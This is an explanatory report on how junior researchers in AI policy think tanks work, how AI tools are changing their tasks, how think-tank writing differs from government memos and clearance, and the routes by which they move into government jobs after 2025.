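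Ghostwriting has some value as training. The junior learns to write in another person's voice, and a well-known byline can get their argument into a newspaper that would otherwise have ignored it. A senior person who values the help may also become a sponsor. Occasional ghostwriting is reasonable as long as the junior also publishes under their own name.

A byline is also a risk, because the junior researcher's name stays on any mistakes and on any position that later becomes awkward. For someone who hopes to work in administrations of both parties, a careful paper on procurement data is safer than an angry column.

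### How AI has changed the work

AI tools were common in policy research by 2026, though survey results vary. The *2026 AI Survey* by the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management, a professional body, received 322 replies in April and May. Of the respondents, 84% had used a general AI assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year, and 33% used AI tools daily or almost daily. On Think Tanks' *Why are think tanks so wrong about think tanks?* reports that 67% of think tanks use AI, mostly for research and communications.

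By contrast, *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis*, a May 2026 article on British think tanks, found that generative AI played a rather insignificant part in analysis. Researchers used it for menial tasks and to publicise their work, while people still came up with the ideas. The article draws on a survey and eight interviews.

These results are compatible, since someone can use a chatbot every day but never to work on an argument. People interested in AI were probably more likely to answer APPAM's survey, which was open to anyone in the field, not only think tank staff. None of the three gives figures for junior staff. The tools have kept improving, so findings from the spring may already understate their use.

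**Literature reviews** have become faster. On Think Tanks' *DARA, trust and the next stage of AI in think tanks* (2026) reports that researchers use AI to search for and summarise papers. It suggests that a think tank might let AI propose a map of the literature but still require people to read the original sources. A junior who reads only summaries won't notice that a famous paper rests on 12 interviews, or that two authors mean different things by the same word.

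Machine translation now works at a scale that would be expensive for any human team. In the PLA study, a language model classified Chinese notices directly, although the paper still acknowledges a colleague's help with translation. An analyst who reads Chinese is still useful, especially for checking the wording that gets published. Analysts who don't can now at least explore material they previously couldn't read.

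**Coding**, meaning both writing programs and labelling data, has changed. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, host Jordan Schneider says AI lets people produce in two hours data graphics that once seemed to need a team and budget like CSET's. Toner replies that a larger team can still do things an individual can't, such as checking results properly and testing when a cheap model is good enough. Juniors therefore gain less from knowing how to write a script and more from recognising when its output is wrong. They still need to understand some code to do that, and CSET still asks for it.

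Think tanks vary most in how they use AI for **drafting**. iNNOV8, a think tank in Iraq, has published a research paper that its AI assistant drafted under human supervision. A trainer quoted by the Center for Global Development says that think tanks have mostly used AI for small improvements, such as drafting a LinkedIn post, and have not handed over whole tasks. CNAS prefers candidates who can use AI to improve how they work but forbids them to use it on their application materials. The ban makes sense because an employer needs to know whether a person can judge a draft before trusting them to produce one with AI.

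Research assistants who do a lot of support work may benefit most from AI at first, because it can already help with event descriptions, itineraries, meeting notes and first drafts of grant reports. The job becomes better training if the employer leaves the saved hours for research, but the employer may assign more events instead.

PolicyViz (2026), discussing the APPAM survey results, reports that only 16% of respondents had received AI training from their university or employer, and that one in five felt very confident using AI in their work. In the same survey, 38% said their institution had no formal rules on AI, so a junior researcher there may have to decide alone whether to paste a confidential interview into a chatbot.

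### Will juniors still learn judgement?

One hope is that juniors will reach the more demanding work sooner. In the PLA study, people still had to decide what counted as an AI contract, settle disputed cases and interpret the totals. An analyst who doesn't have to sort thousands of documents can spend more of the first year on decisions like these. A GovAI fellow could also attempt a data project that would once have taken far more than ten weeks.

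The worry is that people learned to make those decisions by doing the sorting. Someone who has read 500 procurement notices knows what an ordinary one looks like and notices an odd one. An analyst who sees only the cases where a model and a keyword list disagree gets plenty of hard examples but doesn't learn what is normal. On Think Tanks similarly argues that people form judgement by reading, interviewing, revising and testing arguments, and that if AI replaces this work, the result may look polished but contain less knowledge.

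There is no good evidence yet on which effect is stronger for junior researchers, and supervisors can influence the balance. A lead could ask a new analyst to label 200 notices by hand before seeing the model's labels. The analyst would learn the material, and the team would get an error rate it could publish. Since careful researchers need a hand-checked sample anyway, this training would add little work.

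Literature reviews are harder to check. A fact-checker may confirm that a source supports a sentence, but nobody has to confirm that the junior researcher read the rest of the source. A busy supervisor may accept a good summary, and the junior researcher may discover what it left out only when an official asks about it.

Employers could also decide that they need fewer beginners. If software does the reviews and data gathering, a research director who can hire only one person may prefer someone who already has judgement. RAND's plans for "AI analysts" and its recent preference for experienced applicants might suggest this. Hiring fewer beginners would save money for a few years, but think tanks and government would later have fewer experienced people to hire.

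## How think-tank work compares with work inside government

Many junior researchers take a think-tank job because they hope to work in government later. Both jobs involve reading quickly, writing clearly and explaining AI to busy people. But think tanks usually publish their arguments, while officials more often write private notes for one decision-maker and have to get other offices to accept the wording first.

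The most detailed evidence comes from people who have worked in government. Most of them held more senior posts than a junior researcher could expect on joining, and they mainly describe the State Department and the White House. Surveys include many more officials but mostly cover what they read and find useful.

### What Todd Moss found at the State Department

Todd Moss, who now directs a think tank, worked at the Center for Global Development before becoming a deputy assistant secretary of state for African affairs. The standard tool at the Center was a regression comparing economic growth across countries, and papers included tables of statistical results. Moss told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that he never saw a regression table in government. Instead, he received a steady stream of summaries, usually a page or less, covering the minimum he needed to know, which evidence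 was credible, and how to use it in a decision.

On Moss's first day, his boss, Jendayi Frazer, told him to remember that "the enemy is right here in the building". He didn't understand what she meant, but he later learned that the main difficulty was getting the different parts of the US government, and of the State Department itself, to agree, rather than persuading foreign leaders.

Moss compares this to a poker game in which officials use their influence to advance some policies and stop others. Much of it happens before they meet. A scientist who walks into a meeting of 25 people and recognises only five is lost, because the others already know what everyone thinks and have already negotiated.

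When Moss returned to think-tank work, he stopped running cross-country regressions. Most of his policy work is now private memos of one or two pages, each written to get a particular person to do a particular thing. He believes plenty of excellent analysis goes unused because nobody has put it into a form officials can absorb, so rewriting it for them often achieves more than writing another long report.

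Statistics can still be useful to government. Somebody had to judge which evidence was credible before it reached Moss as a one-page summary, and that person may well have read the regression tables.

Jager (2023) describes the State Department similarly in *American Foreign Policy Decision-Making at the Agency Level*. In 15 years of diplomatic work, Jager, a retired army officer who advised the department, never saw a decision that relied on quantitative data. Jager considers this a weakness and blames the department's culture and tight deadlines.

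Officials as a whole seem less averse to numbers. TRIP (2018), a research project at the College of William & Mary, surveyed 625 people who had worked on security, trade or development policy in the executive branch. Of those who answered, 84% called quantitative analysis very or somewhat useful. Only 11% said a very significant obstacle to using academic work was that it is too quantitative, while 56% said lack of time was. A junior researcher therefore has no reason to give up statistics, but needs to be able to explain a result in two minutes.

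### Questions, readers and deadlines

The table lists the usual differences, but some think tanks do most of their work privately, and some government offices write long public reports.

| | Think tank | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The researcher, a supervisor or a funder | A senior official, a scheduled meeting or another department's request |
| Who reads the product | Anyone interested, including officials and journalists | Often one official and a few advisers |
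| Length and deadline | Several pages to a long report, over weeks or months | Often one or two pages, within hours or days |
| Who must agree | A supervisor and sometimes reviewers | Every office with a stake in the matter |
| What counts as success | Officials use the idea | The text clears in time, and agencies carry out the decision |

Dean Ball has worked on AI policy both at think tanks and in government. He held think-tank posts, including a non-resident fellowship at the Foundation for American Innovation, before spending four months of 2025 at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), where he led the drafting of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. He then returned to the foundation, according to MeriTalk. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reports his later move to OpenAI.

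In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball describes the kind of requests that fill a new White House adviser's first morning. A State Department official is about to speak in Indonesia, and the adviser has two hours to approve the remarks. Another department has $27 million in unspent technology funds and wants advice on spending it within three months. Three countries are sending delegations to discuss AI, and somebody has to decide what the United States wants from them. Other people bring the adviser these questions, whereas a GovAI fellow has two weeks to choose a question to work on.

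Officials read what think tanks publish. In TRIP's survey, 42% called think-tank reports very important to their work and another 53% called them somewhat important. Only 19% called scholarly articles very important, while 63% said the same of newspapers and magazines and 70% of classified reports. Of the officials who related social science research to their work, 68% used it mainly as intellectual background, and 24% applied it directly to a specific part of the job. A good policy brief may therefore change how an official thinks about chips without affecting any identifiable decision.

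Long papers can put readers off. In the *2011 Policymaker Survey*, Avey and Desch (2013) asked senior national security officials for examples of research that wasn't useful. One replied, "Any research papers that exceed 10-15 pages." That is only one comment, but it fits Moss's experience.

Government deadlines are also much shorter. Ball said in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a podcast episode recorded on his last day at the White House, that he sometimes had 20 minutes or an hour to think through a complicated question. He limited this claim to the White House, which is probably an extreme case. But deadlines can be short at the State Department too, where Jager reports that officials may receive the final version of a statement minutes before they have to deliver it.

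Success is hard to judge from a think tank. Moss says people often confuse publishing a 75-page report with having an effect, which depends on who uses the report and for what. He says most attempts to influence policy from outside fail. He wants officials to treat the successful ones as their own, so his best work may never appear on anyone's CV.

A government employee may have to support a position that someone else has already chosen. According to research summarised in Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, congressional staff used scientific information to support or defend an established position 73% of the time and to develop a new or evolving one 19% of the time. The figures for scientists on temporary fellowships in those offices were similar, at 68% and 18%, so their research training evidently didn't free them from serving the office's needs.

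### Who has to agree

A think tank's reviewers can criticise a paper, and a supervisor can refuse to publish it. In government, many more people can hold up a document, and some of them work for departments with different aims. Officials call this approval "clearance", which is separate from the security clearance needed to read secrets.

Jager explains how this works when the White House calls a meeting of deputy secretaries on arms control:

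1. The State Department's central secretariat passes the task down through an under secretary and a bureau to the office responsible.
2. Someone in that office drafts the papers, and colleagues in the same bureau comment on them.
3. The office sends the drafts to other bureaus, including those responsible for the affected regions, and to the lawyers. Several dozen offices may take part.
4. Each office edits the text and usually makes its approval conditional on the drafter accepting the changes. There can be hundreds or even thousands of edits and comments.
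5. If the bureaus still disagree, they can send the secretary of state a "split memo" that sets out each side's preferred option.

All this produces only the State Department's own position. Its representative then has to defend that position in the interagency process, where US departments and the White House negotiate a common one. Disputes that officials can't settle go up to a committee of deputy secretaries, then to one of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president.

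Jager thinks this process often favours quick approval over quality and can lead to a policy that nobody opposes but that doesn't solve the problem. But it also lets the people who will carry out a policy see it beforehand, and lets specialists catch mistakes the drafter missed. A think-tank author can ignore an unwelcome objection and still publish, which makes the argument clearer but perhaps the proposal less workable.

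Ball told Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that by late April 2025 the plan's draft was about 75% similar to the version released in July. He spent most of the next two and a half months working with agencies to agree on wording and win over their leaders. He sent each agency mainly the passages that concerned it, so he was in effect running 20 to 40 negotiations at once. When two agencies asked for incompatible changes, whoever was "holding the pen" decided, and that was usually Ball.

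A junior official won't run a process like that but could easily be the person who sends the draft round, records the changes and finds out why one office hasn't replied.

### One question, two documents

In the following example, the departments and the 2018 law are real, but the chips, figures and positions are fictional. The question is whether the United States should require a licence to export chips to China if they fall just below its current performance limit.

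A junior researcher at a think tank might spend four months on a 20-page policy brief about this. The researcher would explain how the present limit works, estimate from trade records how many of the chips Chinese companies buy, and show that enough of them together can do the work of the chips that already need a licence. They would also describe the weaknesses of the trade data and answer the objection that controls encourage China to build a stronger chip industry. The brief would end by recommending that the Commerce Department lower the limit.

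A decision memo is a private note, often one or two pages, that helps a named official choose between options. An official at Commerce might have a day to write this one:

A memo written inside government might be for a Deputy Secretary of Commerce who has to decide by noon on Wednesday, before Thursday's deputies' meeting, whether Commerce should support a licence requirement for chips just below the current limit. In this example, officials estimate with moderate confidence that Chinese companies bought about 200,000 of these chips last year. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce issue the rule without first inviting public comments. Defense supports the rule, Energy has no objection, State wants six weeks to consult two allies whose companies sell similar chips, and Commerce's own licensing office objects unless it gets 12 more staff. The rule would cost up to $2 billion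 a year in lost US sales, plus $2.4 million for licensing staff, which this year's budget doesn't include. The memo lists three options: issue the rule now, issue it in six weeks after State has consulted the allies, or keep the current limit and collect better sales data. The recommendation is to wait the six weeks and keep the consultations confidential, because buyers may stockpile chips if they learn of the plan.

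The memo adds the legal authority, the agencies' positions, the cost to the department and the timing. A good researcher outside government could find the law, estimate the lost sales and perhaps guess the Defense Department's view from public statements, but would be unlikely to know about the licensing office's staff shortage or State's six weeks without asking someone there.

The think-tank brief recommends the policy its author thinks is best, while the government memo recommends a version that other departments can probably accept.

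The memo leaves out the method and the earlier research, and reduces the doubts about the data to "moderate confidence". It also omits the argument that controls might strengthen China's chip industry. If that argument is right, all three options could be irrelevant, but an official with a day to write is unlikely to find out whether it is. Debates like that have to happen before the memo is written, and a published brief is a good place for them.

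Memo writers also gain a good deal of power from choosing what to leave out. Ball complained to Statecraft about memos that arrived with a recommendation, a two-hour deadline and almost none of the context he needed to question them. fp21's *The Bayes Brief* also criticizes the typical State Department memo because it serves one decision and nobody reuses the knowledge in it. A think-tank report stays available for the next person who faces the question.

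Some experimental evidence suggests that officials want the kind of information the memo adds. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 US local government employees pairs of fictional programmes on housing, crime or staff wellbeing and asked which programmes they would recommend. The researchers randomly varied 15 facts about each programme. The table shows how much some of these facts changed the chance of a recommendation.

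| Comparison | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Large effect rather than none | 28 |
| Favourable rather than unfavourable politics | 8.9 |
| Low rather than high cost | 5.7 |
| Existing processes can deliver it, rather than new staff or money | 5.4 |
| 5,000 people in the study rather than 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment rather than focus group | 2.2 (not statistically significant) |

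Spohn and colleagues also used an AI model to code nearly 16,000 research documents, just over half of them policy reports. About 88% described how the researchers had evaluated the programme. Only about 30% gave its cost, and fewer than 12% discussed the political context. A junior researcher who learns to write in the usual way will thus get much more practice at describing methods than at covering costs and politics.

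Fewer than 1% of the people invited took part in the experiment, and city employees choosing a housing programme are in a very different position from federal officials deciding on chip exports. The results still fit what Moss and Ball describe. Participants gave large effects about the same weight whatever method had produced them, and a large effect even made a study seem more rigorous. This shows why government needs people with research training, who can notice when an impressive number comes from a poor study.

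### Which skills carry over

Fast synthesis, clear writing and subject knowledge appear to transfer best. Ball wrote his first draft of the Action Plan in about two weeks, and the finished document was not very different. He had done most of the research before he joined the White House, and he calls the writing by far the easiest part. This is strong evidence that these skills can transfer, though Ball was an experienced writer and the assignment suited him unusually well.

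Skill at briefing probably transfers to government too. Ball found that job titles mattered less at the White House than he had expected, and that people gained influence by saying something helpful in meetings. This was especially true of AI, because many colleagues had no settled way of thinking about it. A junior researcher who has answered officials' questions about a dataset has practised something similar. The main adjustment is that officials speak for their department or the president, so they can't test a half-formed idea in public as a think-tank researcher might.

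Think-tank work teaches only part of the process knowledge used in government, which is knowing who holds which powers, when decisions are made and who will object. Someone at a think tank can learn which department issues export rules and how a draft moves between committees. Outsiders can also know more than officials about some things. Moss says outsiders often hear about an agency's plans long before officials at other agencies do, because they talk to people across government.

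This knowledge goes out of date, however. Ball had heard that White House staff strongly influenced the Biden administration's rules on AI chip exports, whereas the Trump administration generally let the Commerce Department manage its own rules. In May 2025, a reorganisation of the National Security Council moved many technology questions to OSTP, and anything vaguely related to AI went to Ball by default. A researcher relying on the old arrangements would have lobbied the wrong office.

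People seem to learn to clear text and handle objections mainly by doing it. Before he started negotiating, Ball asked former OSTP staff from every administration since Bill Clinton's second term how to be effective, but he calls his first interagency meeting a disaster that a more experienced colleague had to rescue. He was getting better by the second or third, and after the fourth a veteran staffer praised how he had run it. He picked up the basics within four months.

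Ball was less confident about putting the plan into practice, which he called "an entirely separate skillset". He understood the technology, but getting an intelligence agency to do something required different knowledge. He expected to do a B-plus job of carrying out the plan, and that was one of his reasons for leaving.

There is less evidence on budgets and procurement, the process by which government buys goods and services. In Ball's $27 million example, laws restrict what the department can do with the money, and an adviser who doesn't know them can't give useful advice. Helping with a think tank's grant budget teaches someone to track spending, but federal money has its own rules. An analyst working with the Chinese contract data that McFaul and colleagues at CSET studied would have learned about the results of procurement, but not how to write a contract.

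Avey and Desch's survey provides broader but less direct support for learning on the job. Avey and Desch asked 210 senior national security officials where they had acquired their most important intellectual skills. Half chose field or work experience, 27% formal education, and 11% professional education or job training. But "work experience" could include a think-tank job, and respondents had spent an average of 24 years in government. Their answers suggest that people learn a lot by working, but not that the work has to be in government.

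Jager lists courses called "Navigating the Interagency" and "Washington Tradecraft" at the State Department's Foreign Service Institute, so the department evidently doesn't assume that its staff arrive with these skills. According to Jager, it gives new officers no training in analysis or decision-making. Someone from a think tank may therefore have analytical skills that colleagues haven't had much chance to develop, but know less than they do about how to get a document approved.

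### The case for learning the subject first

The best argument for working at a think tank before entering government is that officials have very little time to study anything, so they depend on what they already know. Going straight into government, however, lets people start learning its processes sooner.

Ball says a new White House adviser may have 20 or 30 minutes to think about each request on the first day, about ten by the second week, and five or fewer by the end of the first month. He concluded that the White House was a poor place to develop policy ideas and that people had to arrive with them "fully baked". TRIP found that lack of time is the main obstacle to using academic work, which supports his view, although the survey covered only academic research.

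On this view, a junior researcher who spends two years reading about export controls gains knowledge that will be hard to acquire later. Ball learned to run a meeting in a few months, but he could not have done several years of reading in that time. Think-tank work could therefore be good preparation for government, even though the daily tasks are so different.

Moss puts less weight on expertise. He works on nuclear power without knowing any nuclear engineering, because he can call people who do. He thinks specialists who arrive believing they have the ideal answer are unlikely to change policy, since they don't know the political context and may not recognise a modest improvement as a success. Newcomers need to know the basics of their field and some of its history, but they can ask others for the rest.

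Ball and Moss disagree less than they seem to. Ball needed finished ideas because the White House had asked him to write a strategy. Moss is talking about getting a policy adopted, which takes contacts and patience, and Ball agrees that this was the harder part. A junior official is more likely to start by helping with someone else's policy, so knowing the process will matter almost at once. Subject knowledge may help later, when a senior colleague needs an answer within the hour and the junior official is the only one in the office who has read the research.

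It is also hard to build up knowledge of AI in advance, because some of it goes out of date quickly. Detailed knowledge of what models could do in 2024 was of limited use by 2026. Understanding how export licences work, how to judge a test of a model's abilities, or what earlier attempts at regulation got wrong should stay useful for longer. A junior researcher who can choose between projects might give some weight to how long the knowledge gained from each will stay useful.

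### Practising for government from outside

Memo exercises are the easiest way to prepare for government work. Horizon teaches memo writing in its training for fellows, and any think tank could ask junior staff to turn each policy brief they publish into a one-page memo. The exercise would be most useful with a short deadline and a requirement to cover the legal authority, the likely positions of other departments, the cost and the timing. A colleague who has worked in government could mark the memo, since other researchers may not notice that an option is illegal or that an important office has been left out.

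Junior staff can also practise handling objections by sending the memo to colleagues who each play a different department. Before Ball sent out parts of the Action Plan, he similarly had an AI model simulate how agencies might respond, so that he could anticipate their criticism. A junior researcher can easily do the same, although a chatbot probably won't know that an office is short of staff or that two officials don't get on.

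Private briefings bring researchers closer to the work done inside government. Moss tests ideas on officials long before publishing them. When Moss and a colleague, Ben Leo, first proposed what became the US International Development Finance Corporation, Senator Bob Corker called it a terrible idea. They came back with answers to his objections. By the third conversation, Corker's aide was suggesting improvements, and the proposal had changed considerably. A junior researcher who sat in on those meetings would have learned to tell fatal objections from ones that a redraft could fix.

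Junior staff get this training only if senior colleagues bring them along to meetings with officials. Like ghostwriting, it leaves them with little work they can show others, because officials speak freely only if the conversation stays private.

Temporary government postings come closest to the experience of working inside government. Some of GovAI's research scholars have taken secondments, and an IPA assignment can bring someone from a university or other eligible organization into a federal agency. A person on such a posting can send a draft to an office that has the power to block it.

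Ball's experience suggests that a few months may be enough to learn the basics of clearing a document, provided the host lets the visitor do it and doesn't just ask for more research. Budgeting takes longer to learn because a federal department starts planning its spending well over a year before the money arrives. A six-month posting covers only part of that cycle, so anyone who wants to learn budgeting should ask which part before accepting.

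## How junior researchers move on

Most junior researchers leave their think tank after two or three years, usually for a junior government job, graduate school or another policy job. Think tanks do promote people, but they have plenty of jobs for assistants, some for established experts and not many in between.

Evidence on these moves comes from job notices, CSET's staff list, a few alumni profiles, practitioners' advice and federal workforce statistics. It shows fairly well which routes exist, but not how many people try each one and fail.

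### Why there are few mid-level jobs

In principle, an assistant can move up to leading projects and then running a programme. The first promotion is the hardest to get. Think tanks fund much of their research with project grants, and many programmes are small, so the money often covers only one established expert and an assistant. A mid-level researcher costs more than an assistant and usually can't bring in grants yet. CSET's *Research Analysts* notice lists pay of up to $80,000, while CSET pays research fellows at least $100,000.

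CNAS tied its 2025 technology post to a three-year project. It also appoints its fellows for three years, according to its *Fellow / Senior Fellow, Technology and National Security Program*, so an assistant who becomes a fellow may soon be looking for work again.

80,000 Hours explains that senior posts generally go to people who have a doctorate or have held a senior job in government, academia or business. In 2026 CSET wanted its senior fellows to have at least five years in senior public service roles or ten years in the private sector. An analyst would struggle to meet either condition by staying at CSET.

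Junior researchers who leave a think tank can return at a much higher level, but it may take a long time. Lindsey Ford started at CNAS as a research associate in about 2008. She became a deputy assistant secretary of defense in 2021, then a senior director at the National Security Council, and returned to CNAS in 2026 (CNAS, 2026).

### Is AI policy different?

This picture of think-tank careers dates from 2021, before ChatGPT brought new money and attention to AI policy. CSET no longer fits it well. In July 2026, it listed four research analysts (including data analysts), nine senior analysts, seven research fellows and three senior fellows, not counting non-residents. The middle grades were much larger than the lowest, although CSET was hiring several analysts at the time.

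Some of these people moved up within CSET. Mina Narayanan is listed as a research analyst on CSET's page about its working culture and as a senior research analyst on its staff list. Helen Toner was CSET's director of strategy and now runs the centre.

Funding explains this better than growth does, at least at CSET, which had 53 full-time staff after its first three years and about 49 people in July 2026, again leaving out non-residents. By August 2021, CSET had raised more than $100 million to last through 2025, and it credits its donors with freeing researchers from short-term contracts. A think tank with several years of funding has less reason to let people go just as they become useful.

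Evidence from other employers is mixed. When CNAS expanded its AI work in December 2025, it announced a senior fellow from the State Department, a research associate and a research assistant, which fits the old pattern of hiring senior and junior staff but no one in between (CNAS, 2025). RAND's residencies, which pay more and require more experience, look more like the missing mid-level jobs. An assistant at one think tank may therefore have to move to another to get a mid-level job.

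CSET also seems to have made it easier to become a research fellow. In its 2023 notice *Research Fellow CyberAI*, CSET asked for five years' experience from applicants with a master's and three from those with a doctorate or law degree. It now asks for three years with any graduate degree for its frontier AI team, though this compares only two notices, for different teams.

Finding such people appears to be hard. In October 2025, CSET advertised for someone to lead its frontier AI work (*Research or Senior Fellow*, 2025), and it was still accepting applications a year later. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, may have found the reason in 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Organisations had many promising juniors but too few senior people to supervise them, so they preferred to hire people who could work alone. Most of the interviews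 concerned technical research, but a policy team with a vacant lead post is also short of senior people to supervise juniors.

A junior researcher who has run a project and managed an intern can therefore reasonably hope for a mid-level job in AI policy. The next step up is still difficult. 80,000 Hours lists CSET's other research lead vacancy, on national security uses of AI, as a job for someone with at least ten years' experience.

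CSET doesn't intend its mid-level jobs to be permanent either. In an older notice on On Think Tanks, it encourages research fellows to enter public service afterwards. Even Cole McFaul, who had been promoted and was first author of the prominent paper on China's military suppliers, seems to have left at about the usual time. He was no longer on CSET's staff list in July 2026, a little over three years after first publishing there.

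### Who decides, and how long it takes

Junior researchers can move into government by six routes, which they often combine. For example, a former boss might recommend a researcher for a job in Congress.

| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | What think-tank work contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation by a sponsor | The official with a vacancy | Unpredictable | A senior person who knows the junior's work |
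| Following an appointed manager | The manager, usually with White House or agency approval | Depends on elections and appointments | The manager's trust and knowledge of the subject |
| IPA assignment | The agency and the employer | No fixed time to arrange; lasts up to two years at first | An eligible employer and specialist knowledge |
| Placement fellowship | The programme, then the host | Nearly a year from application to placement | Writing samples, references and years of experience |
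| Congressional staff job | The member's or committee's office | Often weeks once there is a vacancy | Contacts, knowledge of the subject and short memos |
| Ordinary federal hiring | The agency | Often months | Experience that matches the job announcement |

### Sponsors and managers who are appointed

A mentor gives advice, while a sponsor also recommends a junior colleague for jobs or brings them along when changing jobs. Recommendations matter so much because applications reveal little about how someone works. MATS Research found that employers relied most on having worked with a candidate or on the word of a trusted colleague. They gave little weight to general praise from professors, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

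Two or three years at a think tank give a senior colleague time to form a detailed opinion of a junior researcher. People MATS interviewed said three months was often too short to tell who could work independently. A GovAI fellow may therefore leave with a weaker recommendation than a CNAS assistant of equal ability, even if the fellow's project was better.

An assistant who supports one senior fellow may find a strong sponsor but has few alternatives if the two fall out. At CSET, early-career researchers host informal talks with senior fellows, partly to build relationships with people who don't manage them.

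Sponsors can also come from outside the office. Todd Moss told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that he had swapped jokes and bits of news for ten years with people he knew when they were congressional interns, and that some of them now held very influential positions. Such contacts may help a think-tank assistant as much as a famous boss does.

A junior researcher's chance of following a manager into government depends on timing and on having the right skills for the new office. Some jobs that support political appointees are themselves political appointments, so party ties can matter. A manager who moves into a small White House team may have no job to offer, even to an assistant they liked.

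CSET shows how staff might follow a senior colleague into government. CSET's report on its first three years records that its founding director, Jason Matheny, took a national security post at the White House in February 2021. By the time the report came out, Saif Khan, who had joined CSET in 2019 after a career as a technology lawyer, was working at the White House's NSC on an IPA assignment.

The report doesn't say that Matheny brought Khan in. Khan had written widely noticed reports on computer chip supply chains and testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In June 2021 the White House published a review of chip supply chains that extensively cited CSET's work on the chip workforce. Officials who wanted a chip specialist had good reason to choose Khan without Matheny's recommendation. Khan also wasn't a new graduate, so the case is better evidence of the value of rare expertise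 than of a typical research assistant's prospects.

CSET's report also profiles three people in more junior roles. Cindy Martinez, a student analyst, went to the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center but had already advised senior officials at the Department of Homeland Security. Tina Huang, a research analyst, spent time in a congressional office through a CSET fellowship and then took a policy job at Stanford. Darrin Gladman, who analysed data at CSET as an intern, became a data scientist at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. None of the profiles mentions a boss who took a junior colleague along.

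### What the revolving-door counts mean

Think tanks have sent large numbers of people into government whenever the White House changed hands:

- Early in the Obama administration, more than 60% of assistant secretaries at the State Department came from think tanks.
- By January 2018, at least 66 employees and alumni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had joined the first Trump administration.
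- During 2021, the Biden administration gave more than 100 former think-tank employees influential and senior positions.

A comparable total for the administration that took office in 2025 is harder to find. At least two of its original cabinet secretaries, Brooke Rollins and Linda McMahon, came from the leadership of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded in 2021. In AI policy, Dean Ball moved from think-tank work to the White House.

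These figures mostly concern senior people, who may have spent only the years between two administrations at a think tank. An assistant secretary who served one president, wrote reports for four years and then served another counts as a hire from a think tank, although the first government job may have mattered more. The figures also leave out everyone who hoped for an appointment and didn't get one. They are good evidence that junior researchers work near future officials, but they don't show how likely a research assistant is to become one.

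### A posting on loan

The Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement* explains that an agency can bring someone in on an IPA assignment without its usual hiring process. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal research unit that uses such assignments, the first agreement can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. The person stays on the home employer's payroll, and the agency may repay all, some or none of the cost.

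The employer's legal status therefore matters to a junior researcher. CSET qualifies because it is part of a university. According to the GSA, the government's property and purchasing agency, an independent think tank has to be certified as an "other organization" by the agency that wants the researcher, so an interested official there can help a good deal.

To qualify, the worker must also have spent at least 90 days in a "career position" with the home employer, according to the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. OPM, the federal personnel office, excludes students in research assistant and similar temporary jobs, which probably rules out CSET's student assistants. A think tank that hires assistants on fixed terms should ask the agency's lawyers early whether those jobs count as career positions.

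CSET calls its IPA assignments Public Service Fellowships. Researchers near the end of their time there can ask to spend a year in an agency, which can lead into their next job. But in July 2026, CSET's *Empowering Tomorrow's Leaders* listed only one person currently on a posting, research fellow Josh Goldstein, at the government's cybersecurity agency. CSET had about two dozen analysts and fellows in all. An analyst may not get a posting, but it is worth asking about at a job interview.

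### Placement fellowships and Congress

A placement fellowship suits someone whose think-tank contract is ending and who has no sponsor with a job to offer. Two or three years as a research assistant can provide enough experience for Horizon's government placements, which are closed to its junior fellows. The wait between applying and starting is long, so an assistant whose contract ends in June has to apply the previous August.

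Members of Congress and committees hire their own staff, without a central process. Entry-level jobs are open to people with little experience, but think-tank papers don't help much in getting them. Jarom Gordon, writing for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, advises that a good letter to a constituent is a more useful writing sample than a ten-page research paper. New staff assistants also handle requests for flags flown over the Capitol and help constituents who are having trouble with a federal agency.

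A research assistant who has spent three years on export controls may find that work frustrating and would do better to look for a legislative job in an office that deals with technology. Short memos help because policy employers almost everywhere accept them as proof that an applicant can explain a problem and set out options. Researchers who already talk to congressional staff about their think tank's research can also ask them about openings.

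### Federal hiring since 2025

The ordinary route into an agency has become much harder. President Trump froze civilian hiring on 20 January 2025 and extended the freeze until 15 October, according to OPM's *Frequently Asked Questions Extended Federal Civilian Hiring Freeze* (2025). Another order that October required committees of senior officials to approve most new hires. In February 2026, applicants were still waiting for hiring to resume, according to UMass Lowell's *The U.S. federal government hiring freeze is ending* (2026). The university's careers office also warned them about the "4-to-1" rule, which limited agencies to one hire for every four people who left.

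In the first half of 2025, the 24 largest agencies lost about 134,000 employees and hired about 66,000, according to GAO (2026), the audit office that works for Congress. The agencies had approved about 144,000 more people to resign by the end of the year. Across the government, about 322,000 people left in 2025 and 102,000 joined, roughly three departures for each new hire, according to OPM totals that Baehler, a public administration scholar at American University, cites.

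New employees also had less protection than they might have expected. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) describes agencies dismissing people still in their probationary or trial periods, and Baehler counts 7,000 such dismissals. Most departures were voluntary and these dismissals were a small share of the total, but someone leaving a secure think-tank job for an agency has reason to find out how long probation lasts.

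The Presidential Management Fellows Program used to bring people with new graduate degrees into the civil service and train them as future leaders. In 2017, only 417 of more than 6,300 applicants became finalists, according to the Watson Institute's *Rachel Lowenstein Named Presidential Management Fellowship Finalist*, and finalists still had to find an agency that would appoint them. In February 2025, President Trump ordered the Office of Personnel Management to end the program. Junior researchers who had planned to get a master's and then apply lost their most obvious route into the civil service.

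OPM has since started to recruit young people again. US Black Engineer's *New hiring initiatives target early career talent* (2026) reports that the agency launched an Early Career Talent Network on 30 March 2026, with jobs in finance, human resources, engineering, project management and procurement. Policy analysis isn't on the list, but a researcher who wants to learn how government buys AI might consider a procurement job, because few think tanks can teach this.

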